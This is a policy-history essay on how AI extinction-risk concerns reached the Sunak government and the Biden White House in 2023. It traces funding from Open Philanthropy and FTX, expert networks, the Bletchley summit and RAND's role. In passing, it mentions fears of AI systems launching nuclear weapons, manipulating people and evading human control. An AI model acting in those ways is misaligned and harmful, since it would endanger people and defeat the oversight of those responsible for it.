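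Yudkowsky is a useful comparison because he had been warning about superintelligent machines for some twenty years without a laboratory or a university post. In March Jean-Pierre laughed at a question based on his article. In May, after scientists and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, she gave a dull but serious answer. The messengers were not the only difference between the two briefings. Yudkowsky had demanded an end to the development of large models everywhere, while the statement's signatories had made no specific demand. Doocy had also worded the March question to sound absurd, and AI company heads had visited the White House between the two briefings.

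### Who organised the statement, and who paid

Most of the people who spoke were outside effective altruism, but the Center for AI Safety had received money from both of the movement's largest donors. Besides the FTX money, it received $5.16 million for general costs in the month FTX went bankrupt, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). Good Ventures, a foundation Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna use for many of their gifts, lists the next two grants in *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023).

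| Date | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2022 | FTX | At least $6.5 million |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5.16 million |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1.43 million |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4.03 million |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1.87 million |

In the six months before the statement's release, Open Philanthropy had awarded the Center about $10.6 million, considerably more than the known payments from FTX. This money allowed the Center to keep working after its other large donor went bankrupt, though it may not have been intended to replace what FTX would have given. If Bankman-Fried had been the Center's only big funder, there might well have been no statement in May 2023, or at least none from this organisation.

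These ties were easy to find. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and FTX's new managers raised the Center's payments in court. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that on 25 October 2023 they asked a bankruptcy judge for permission to subpoena the Center for information about the donations. They said the Center had refused to provide an accounting voluntarily, and that a phone call in August and emails in early October had not resolved the matter, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). Such requests were part of a much wider effort to recover money. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, the managers collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them.

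The day after that court filing, Sunak gave the speech that echoed the Center's sentence. He may not have known about the filing, and his speechwriters had probably finished by then. An opponent could have used the connection to embarrass him, but it does not seem to have hurt the speech or the summit that followed.

The distinction between the speakers, the organisers and the donors helps to explain this. An official who saw Hinton's name had little reason to ask who had sent him the statement. Hinton had left Google and given his warnings before it came out, so his views did not depend on the Center, and neither did Altman's testimony. The Center gave several hundred people a way to say the same thing on the same day. Donors linked to effective altruism paid for most of that work, so the movement contributed to the policy gains even where its name was absent.

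In October, Open Philanthropy gave the Center what it called an "exit grant", enough to cover about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) does not connect the decision with FTX.

### Famous people had warned before

Eminent people had also warned about AI in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Musk and Russell. No government responded with anything like the measures of 2023, so fame and expertise were evidently not enough to prompt them.

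The signatories in 2015 mainly wanted researchers to study the problem, which required little from ministers, and very few ministers had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. By 2023 the requests and the audience had changed, and so had the speakers. Hinton had given up his job to speak, and the heads of companies with a famous product had joined in. It is impossible to say how much each change mattered, but the failure of 2015 suggests that messengers needed the attention that ChatGPT brought.

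Italy's privacy order showed that a government could respond to ChatGPT without any concern about human extinction. Scientists and company heads gave ministers a reason to look at frontier risk in particular, though not everywhere. In Sweden, for example, academics published warnings in newspapers, but politicians did not take them up in their own articles. Professors may need regular access to a prime minister, not just a newspaper column, before their standing has much influence.

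### Experts who disagreed and executives with something to sell

Distinguished scientists also took the other side, so officials could not settle the question by following the most decorated experts. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Other sceptics thought the technology was too immature to threaten humanity's existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers from systems already in use.

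This disagreement weakened the warning less than one might expect. A minister only had to believe that Hinton might be right, and the statement's signers asked for nothing more specific than making the risk a priority. A research institute or a summit is a small commitment in response to a danger that some leading experts take seriously and others reject. A ban on training large models would have required much more agreement. The weak measures of 2023 are about what one would expect from governments that found the messengers credible but could see that the experts were divided.

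The company heads faced a different suspicion, that their warnings were a marketing ploy, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised that possibility in its headline. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* cited critics who pointed to harms already happening, such as exploited labour and stolen data. Altman may also have supported licences out of self-interest, because a large company can more easily afford the required lawyers and tests than a new competitor can.

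These motives are plausible, but they do not explain everything. Altman made his 2015 remark before he had any AI product to advertise. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and three years later he was still warning about AI. In September 2026, according to Semafor, he told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

Commercial interest may even have made the company heads more persuasive. Governments are used to hearing from companies that their products are safe, so an executive who says the opposite seems to be speaking against his own interest. But the admission required little of the executives, since the one-sentence statement they signed contained no rules and they went on building larger models. Their response to proposed binding laws was a better test of their sincerity, and several AI companies later opposed such laws.

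### Politicians who knew that they did not know

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that experts had so much influence in 2023 because politicians knew how little they understood AI and urgently wanted someone to explain it. Few people could do so well, and many of those who could were worried about safety, so politicians heard the warning along with the explanation. Politicians also had few opinions of their own to weigh against the warning. Leicht's main example is Sunak, who met repeatedly with prominent safety advocates before the British institute was founded and the Bletchley summit took place.

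A survey at Harvard University offers some support for this. In March 2026 the university hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on human extinction from AI that Yudkowsky co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20 per cent lowered it.

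Newcomers moved most, as Leicht's argument predicts, but the same pattern would also appear if people with firm views were simply harder to move in either direction. The audience had chosen to attend and was hardly typical, since 93 per cent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. No comparison group heard the same case from a different speaker. An estimate given straight after a talk may also not last until the following week, let alone until someone has to vote on a bill.

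Leicht wrote his essay after the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, publicly rejected the emphasis on safety. By then, Leicht argued, the approach of 2023 had stopped working in the countries that matter most for AI. Politicians had learned more about AI, though many overestimated their understanding of it, and they no longer wanted neutral introductions from experts. That left ordinary lobbying for one policy over another, which requires allies and political capital.

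The experts also no longer seemed neutral. In 2023, an advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about restraining big technology companies, and neither had heard the other argument. By 2025, many Republicans saw AI safety as a form of Biden-era regulation. An aide could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, the California safety-testing bill that the governor vetoed, and Washington was so polarised that this alone discredited some experts.

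Leicht thinks AI safety had nothing to replace this early advantage. The public supports safety rules in polls but does not rank them among its priorities, much as the message tests on extinction found. Neither American party had adopted the cause. Congress does pass some bills quietly with votes from both parties, but usually only if they cost little, and serious AI safety rules are both expensive and politically difficult. He traces part of the problem to effective altruism, which had chosen to be an elite movement and so never learned to address the general public.

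A reader of the essay compared the experts' situation to the American debate over a nuclear test ban in the 1950s and early 1960s. Scientists who wanted a ban relied on their authority as experts, until equally qualified scientists, including Edward Teller, argued against it. The dispute weakened the case for the ban and the public's image of scientists as objective. LeCun and Hinton could similarly weaken each other's authority, although they had hardly begun to in 2023.

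Leicht's account is an interpretation, and he does not test it against other explanations, such as that Sunak wanted an international role for Britain and found the experts useful. But it would help explain why the FTX connection did so little visible harm, because politicians who badly need a briefing are unlikely to research who funded the briefer's employer. Old donations could begin to matter once politicians start checking experts' backgrounds. But the associations Leicht describes as damaging by 2025 are with Biden, the Democrats and SB 1047, and he does not mention FTX.

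## How AI safety reached the British prime minister

Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman could persuade Rishi Sunak's government only if someone gave them access to it. One explanation of the British gains is that a few well-placed people did so, many of them connected to effective altruism. If that is right, the FTX scandal could have hurt AI safety in Britain mainly by depriving those people of their jobs or contacts.

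An elite network is the set of ties, through employment, funding and acquaintance, that a small group uses to reach decision-makers without public pressure. A lobbyist asks for a decision on behalf of a client, as the Bankman-Fried brothers' pandemic group did in Congress, while a public campaign tries to make voters care enough that politicians have to respond. Members of a network can change policy without asking for anything, as when an adviser tells a prime minister which expert to call or an official brings a former colleague into the department.

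People who share an unusual worry tend to know each other, so their connections alone are weak evidence that they influenced a decision. Showing that a network caused a decision would require evidence that its members had access to the decision-maker beforehand, that his position changed afterwards, and that no other cause was enough to produce the same result, which is by far the hardest of the three to establish.

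### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper ministers presented to Parliament on 29 March, gave existential risk very little space. Ministers planned a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. In a response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, a researcher called even this plan encouraging.

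On 24 April ministers put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK Government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mostly about growth. The taskforce would build "sovereign" British capabilities, spend its money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, and start its first pilots within six months. Ministers also promised work on safety, largely so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to use it.

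A month later Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, he surprised them by turning from the economy to the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and got them to agree that the taskforce could test their models before release.

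The Center for AI Safety published that declaration six days after the meeting, so Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people may have merged separate conversations. But the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement released on the day of the meeting, lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The subject had therefore reached the prime minister before the declaration made headlines.

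Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. By then, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the previous week's expert warning, the May meeting and talks with other G7 leaders. It also argued that leaving the European Union let Britain respond faster to AI.

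Eleven days later the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the taskforce. The UK Government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research". Eight weeks earlier, its main purpose had been to help Britain build and adopt AI. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and said the summit would concentrate on frontier AI.

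In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement and argued that leaders had to act because so many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of the danger. He also told people not to lose sleep over the danger, and admitted that some experts thought it would never happen. He was reluctant to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and announced the AI Safety Institute instead.

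The Bletchley Park summit followed a week later. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that, besides the Declaration, Sunak hailed a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to set up an international panel of experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Between March and November, his government had changed its mind about the danger and the taskforce's purpose, but hardly about regulation.

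### Politico's explanation

Laurie Clarke of the news site Politico argued that advisers sympathetic to effective altruism's concerns had helped push existential risk up the agenda, as had Sunak's close contact with AI companies that had long-standing ties to the movement. Politico's *Archives for Laurie Clarke* dates her article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, to 14 September 2023.

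Much of her evidence was about money. The taskforce had just named four partner organisations, and EA donors had funded three of them. Two of these were the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which assesses whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe. ARC Evals' parent organisation had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $3.25 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.25 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation, and had promised to return the foundation's money. The third, a small group working on how to govern new technology, had started with a grant from one of FTX's regrantors. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who joined the taskforce as a researcher, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and described himself as "EA-adjacent".

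POLITICO also found evidence that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had access to the government. Former civil servants set up the think tank in 2020, and it gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In July, CLTR, GovAI and staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft published a paper on regulating frontier models. According to a CLTR memo, the think tank presented the paper in Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and to senior officials from the science department. Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, was about to start working in that department one day a week. The paper discussed licences for the most powerful models, which Sunak did not adopt.

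In response to Clarke's reporting, a government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced AI policy and said that ministers also wanted to spread the benefits of AI. Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy denied that the movement served AI companies, saying that many of the groups it funded supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Whittlestone shared the worry that companies were dominating the discussion and said she had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit. GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

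The report is more reliable on grants and meetings than on beliefs. Clarke wrote that effective altruists broadly want superintelligent AI "at all costs", yet she also linked the movement to the letter in favour of a pause. Grants also don't show why officials chose to work with an organisation. Few groups outside the AI companies knew how to test a model for catastrophic abilities in 2023, and EA donors were among the few who had funded such work, so a taskforce whose staff knew nobody in the movement might still have chosen some of the same partners.

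### The people who got the meetings

Clarke did not mention Henry de Zoete, who may have done more than anyone to bring the warning into Downing Street. Dunn (2026) writes in *The silent coup*, his account of AI in British government, that de Zoete told the country's most senior civil servant that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had visited the White House and warned that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing AI-generated imitation of a person's voice.

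De Zoete's known ties were to Conservative politics and business, not to effective altruism. He had advised Michael Gove when Gove was education secretary and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to leave the European Union, according to Trendall's (2026) *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Henry de Zoete*, his start-up had money from Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investment firm that Altman once ran. The UK Government's *Henry De Zoete* says he led the work on both the institute and the summit.

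Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, was closer to the movement. TIME reports that he was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies, helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and led the negotiations at Bletchley. Clarke found that he spoke at an effective altruism conference in London that June and urged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or go there on secondment. He also warned them that hyping the apocalypse was not usually a good way to persuade policymakers. A government spokesperson said he was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement", which does not rule out a looser connection.

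Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times in April of a race to "God-like AI". Effective altruists welcomed his appointment and shared the taskforce's job advertisement on their forum. But his documented ties were as an investor in Anthropic and in Conjecture, an AI safety company. He had also co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018.

Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat, according to Dunn. Hassabis's company employed effective altruists on its safety teams, and Jaan Tallinn of the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been an early investor and director. Clarke reported no personal ties to effective altruism for either Hassabis or Hinton, who met Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister. Hinton thought AI might launch nuclear weapons but worried more about its power to persuade. He reportedly asked what a superintelligence could get people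 to do if Donald Trump could send a mob to the Capitol just by tweeting.

AI safety reached Sunak through two overlapping networks. Business and political acquaintances arranged for the heads of AI companies to meet him, while EA-funded organisations supplied research papers, partners and some of the staff. Most of the damage from FTX would have fallen on the EA-funded organisations, and Sunak's contacts with Altman and Hassabis did not depend on them.

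Members of this network did not always give ministers the same message. In November 2024 Hassabis addressed the cabinet of Sunak's Labour successor, Keir Starmer, and presented AI as a solution to the government's problems. Clifford led work on Labour's plan to use AI for economic growth. The network could give its members access to government, but how they used that access also depended on what the government of the day wanted.

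### Why the research centres had won so little before

Research centres on extinction risk had existed in Britain for more than a decade, the best known at Oxford and Cambridge. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, told POLITICO of a push to place people from such centres in policymaking jobs. Yet before 2023 the centres had achieved little in AI policy beyond a short passage in the government's 2021 AI strategy.

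A lack of sympathetic insiders doesn't fully explain this. Dunn writes that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street in July 2019. Cummings recruited scientists, set up a data science team and stayed until November 2020. A group of MPs asked "What's AI?" when one of his recruits, the neuroscientist James Phillips, met them in 2021 to warn that AI models could reflect someone else's politics.

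Haydn Belfield, who works at the Cambridge centre and calls himself an effective altruist, told Clarke that the research centres had petitioned the government for years about pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse." The timing supports him, since ministers did little until after ChatGPT, though he also had some reason to be modest because critics were accusing his colleagues of having too much influence. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* likewise treats ups and downs in political interest as inevitable.

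### Brexit, Sunak and the companies

Britain had its own reasons to want a summit. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, describes it as Sunak's idea, meant to make Britain a major player in AI and to give him a political legacy. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the summit was Sunak's "attempt to show the world that the UK is in the lead". The United States announced its own institute during the summit, and Menon called the timing "insensitive". Dunn thinks Sunak had little choice, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, Britain had no foundation models of its own, and the only role left was to bring other countries together.

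These motives explain why Sunak held a summit, but not why it was about frontier safety. He could have sought a role for Britain after Brexit by hosting a summit on AI in medicine or the future of work. Frontier safety did suit Britain, because the EU was already writing a law, most of the leading companies were American, and no government yet led in testing models. Advocates therefore offered Sunak an argument that fitted his ambitions, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of their argument from the effect of those ambitions.

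Sunak's own interest in technology is a weaker rival explanation. He had spent time in Silicon Valley and, in Dunn's view, understood the new systems better than most people in Westminster. But he was already prime minister, with the same interest, when ministers published the March white paper, so his interest may explain why he listened but cannot explain why his government changed course within a few months.

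AI companies also had something to gain. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Clarke that talk of frontier models gave big technology companies a place in the discussions, because they were building the models. She said it also drew attention away from the products they already sold. But a former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI".

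The companies were able to refuse some of the access to models that the government wanted. Sunak's officials first asked for model weights, according to TIME. The companies would not consider this, since giving one government access would invite requests from others. Officials dropped the request, partly because they found they could run their tests through a chat interface and partly because they needed to keep the companies friendly. The companies in turn agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests. The companies' resistance helps explain why the arrangement stayed voluntary, although the white paper had already favoured light regulation before the May meeting.

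The British case meets the test for a network strongly on access, and the change of position is also clear. But if Altman met Sunak before the white paper came out, as Dunn's "early 2023" suggests, the warning had little immediate effect on policy. The white paper may have been nearly finished, or Sunak may have taken the danger seriously only after GPT-4 and the public warnings that spring. The last condition is only partly met, because ChatGPT and Sunak's ambitions could have led to a summit without pressure from AI safety advocates, though probably not one about frontier risk.

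### Did FTX affect anyone's place?

There is no sign that FTX influenced any of these appointments or invitations. Ministers did not mention it when they announced the summit or Hogarth's job, and neither TIME nor Dunn reports that it came up when Sunak's government made these decisions.

The government looked into Hogarth's investments. Among other measures, he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. He had invested in Anthropic, which had also received most of the money FTX put into AI. But the published terms cover only Hogarth's holdings and don't address who else had invested in the same companies.

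The taskforce's choice of partners is better evidence. Ten months after the bankruptcy, it took on three organisations that had received FTX money, two directly and one through a regrantor. Anyone who wanted to keep the scandal away from the government could have found at least the larger grants with a short search, so either nobody looked or officials looked and did not mind. About seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that two of the three had links to FTX, and the summit still went ahead.

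This does not rule out less visible losses. People left off a guest list seldom learn why, and nobody has compared EA-linked experts with similar experts without that link. The spokesperson took care to place Clifford outside the "core" of the movement, which suggests that the label had become a little embarrassing by September. But critics were already accusing effective altruists of helping Silicon Valley capture British policy, which would have made the label awkward even if FTX had never failed.

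One British attack did use Bankman-Fried, but it came after the decisions. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) claimed that money from him and Dustin Moskovitz had bought respectability for fringe ideas, and that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It was published on 28 December, when the institute was almost two months old. According to the AI Security Institute, Hogarth still chairs it under a Labour government, and de Zoete is now its director.

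## How AI safety reached the White House and Congress

The American AI safety network existed before ChatGPT and was unusually well funded. By early 2022 Open Philanthropy had committed about $108 million to a Washington think tank and to a programme that placed technical experts in government offices, and people from the think tank had already worked in the White House. This network can explain the American gains of 2023 only if it kept its money and people after FTX failed and also changed what the government wrote, which is much harder to show.

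### A think tank for security officials

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies how technologies such as AI affect national security. Open Philanthropy said that governments would probably face growing demands to act on AI, and that the results would depend on the quality of the advice they got. Its staff thought that security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries and too little about accidents and arms races. They also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so lead to premature, harmful regulation. Critics later accused Open Philanthropy of pushing Congress towards strict rules.

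Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. According to ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, Congress had also appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Open Philanthropy valued his reputation among defence and intelligence officials, and believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. His founding team included a former CIA analyst, a former Pentagon cyber official, a former military appeals judge and Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy.

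While Matheny still ran CSET, it received another $8 million for general support, according to Good Ventures. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that Open Philanthropy added $42 million in 2021, enough to keep the centre running through 2025. So CSET had about three years of funding left when FTX went bankrupt.

### Fellows for offices short of experts

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship that would train people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, then pay them to work full-time in Washington for six or twelve months. It expected most of them to have no policy experience. Fellows who worked in Congress would help draft bills, brief members and prepare hearings.

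Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists a January 2022 grant of $2,869,940 for the first class. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy names, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, where one worked for Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the other for a Commerce subcommittee. Several fellows had posts in health or biosecurity rather than AI.

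Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the programme and turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, he recalled meeting people with excellent technical knowledge whom policy organisations thought too risky to hire. Horizon paid most fellows $105,000 a year, far less than they could earn in industry. It spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Its other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

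The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies, and Horizon was not the only one to do so. TechCongress aimed to have 24 technologists in Congress in 2023 (*Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements*, 2023). *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid White House science staff. Demand for fellows was high even before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each of its fellows in 2020, and that about 100 congressional offices had wanted the 30 fellows of another programme in 2019.

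### Officials already in post

Matheny left CSET in March 2021 for senior posts on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Government records cited in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help craft AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

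The same article repeats a description of Buchanan as one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The Biden administration announced the first restrictions in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The network may therefore have had some influence on policy while Bankman-Fried was still rich, though through arguments about China rather than extinction.

Matheny became head of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the American government, in July 2022, according to his profile on the OECD's AI website, *Jason Matheny*. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him in the White House, also went to RAND. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He used it for a training programme and a research fund on emerging technology, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND more, as the table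 shows. The biosecurity figure is uncertain because Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports $10 million in May 2023, while Open Philanthropy lists $14 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the October gift.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million |
| By early 2021 | CSET | $8 million |
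| 2021 | CSET | $42 million |
| January 2022 | First class of fellows | $2.9 million |
| *November 2022* | *FTX goes bankrupt* | |
| April 2023 | RAND, emerging technology | $5.5 million |
| May 2023 | RAND, biosecurity | $10 million or $14 million |
| October 2023 | RAND, emerging technology | $10.5 million |

### From the May meeting to the October order

In early May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. Seven companies made their voluntary commitments in July, and Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. By then, officials had been in contact with the companies for nearly six months.

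Researchers at RAND were also making proposals. On 19 April Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. According to Politico, he claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final. On 19 September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney responded that testimony from him and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

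About a week before Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected shortly. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports the remark. The remark is good evidence that RAND supplied analysis and that Matheny thought officials had used it. But a chief executive has every reason to sound successful when talking to his own staff, and "informed" could mean anything from being cited in a footnote to providing a draft.

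Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a stronger claim in a 2024 letter to Matheny. He cited a later Politico report that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting duty. He added that the order included all six policy recommendations from Alstott's testimony. Cruz also noted that a RAND spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

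Cruz's letter is partisan and careless in places. He presented the order as a plan to censor Americans, and called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He also asked RAND to describe its role, which suggests that he had not seen the drafts. The order's match with Alstott's testimony does not prove much either. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials had probably already written much of it, so he may have been recommending what he knew or hoped it would contain.

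Both Matheny and the spokesperson acknowledged that RAND contributed to the order. It is not known whether officials would have written much the same thing without RAND, since they already had the companies' July promises and the March open letter to work from. But RAND is a second plausible route, besides the companies, by which concern about models that evade human control could have entered the order.

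RAND's Matheny and Alstott had both recommended licensing, Matheny to Congress and Alstott to congressional staff, but the executive order only required companies to report.

### Politico's report on the fellows

Politico's investigation, published about two weeks before Biden signed the order, found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich and the Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI with the Republican Josh Hawley, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September.

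Open Philanthropy had also supported outside experts whom officials and reporters consulted. For example, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security received one of its grants in 2020 and later advocated licensing.

Critics told Politico that the fellows would steer policy towards extinction risk and away from harms that were already happening. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that Congress would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the network's concerns "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress would consider AI only once and briefly, so any time it spent on extinction would leave less for other problems.

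Others objected to the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the April gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board, and in September 2023 Matheny joined a trust that helps oversee the company. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have an interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows' money came from.

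Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, send fellows to particular offices or select them for their belief in long-term risks. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. He also said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

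The reply about selection is only partly convincing. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Such an advertisement can attract people who already hold a view without anyone testing them for it. Yet the fellows did not all agree, and the Washington Examiner later found that some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

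Levine and Raji also disagreed about who would gain from strict rules. Raji expected licences to protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could afford to comply. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden those rich companies and leave smaller ones alone. Both could be right, because a start-up that builds small models would never reach a high threshold, but one that wanted to catch up with OpenAI would have to cross it. The companies also disagreed with each other. Sam Altman had asked Congress for licences, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". This makes it difficult to see the network as simply carrying out the industry's wishes.

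Politico showed that the fellows were well placed, but it did not identify a clause or a vote that any of them had changed. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI and mostly worked on a biotechnology commission, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Offices under criticism tend to play down such roles, so these statements do not settle how much the fellows influenced policy. Most of Biden's order dealt with other subjects, so the critics' fear did not come true there.

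### Why the network outlasted FTX

The network may have survived because its money came from someone other than Bankman-Fried. The Bankman-Fried brothers' pandemic campaign also included people who had experience with Congress, but most of it collapsed with FTX. CSET's grants came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Politico and Cruz both had good reason to look for embarrassing donors, and neither reported any FTX money at CSET, Horizon or RAND, though this does not prove there was none.

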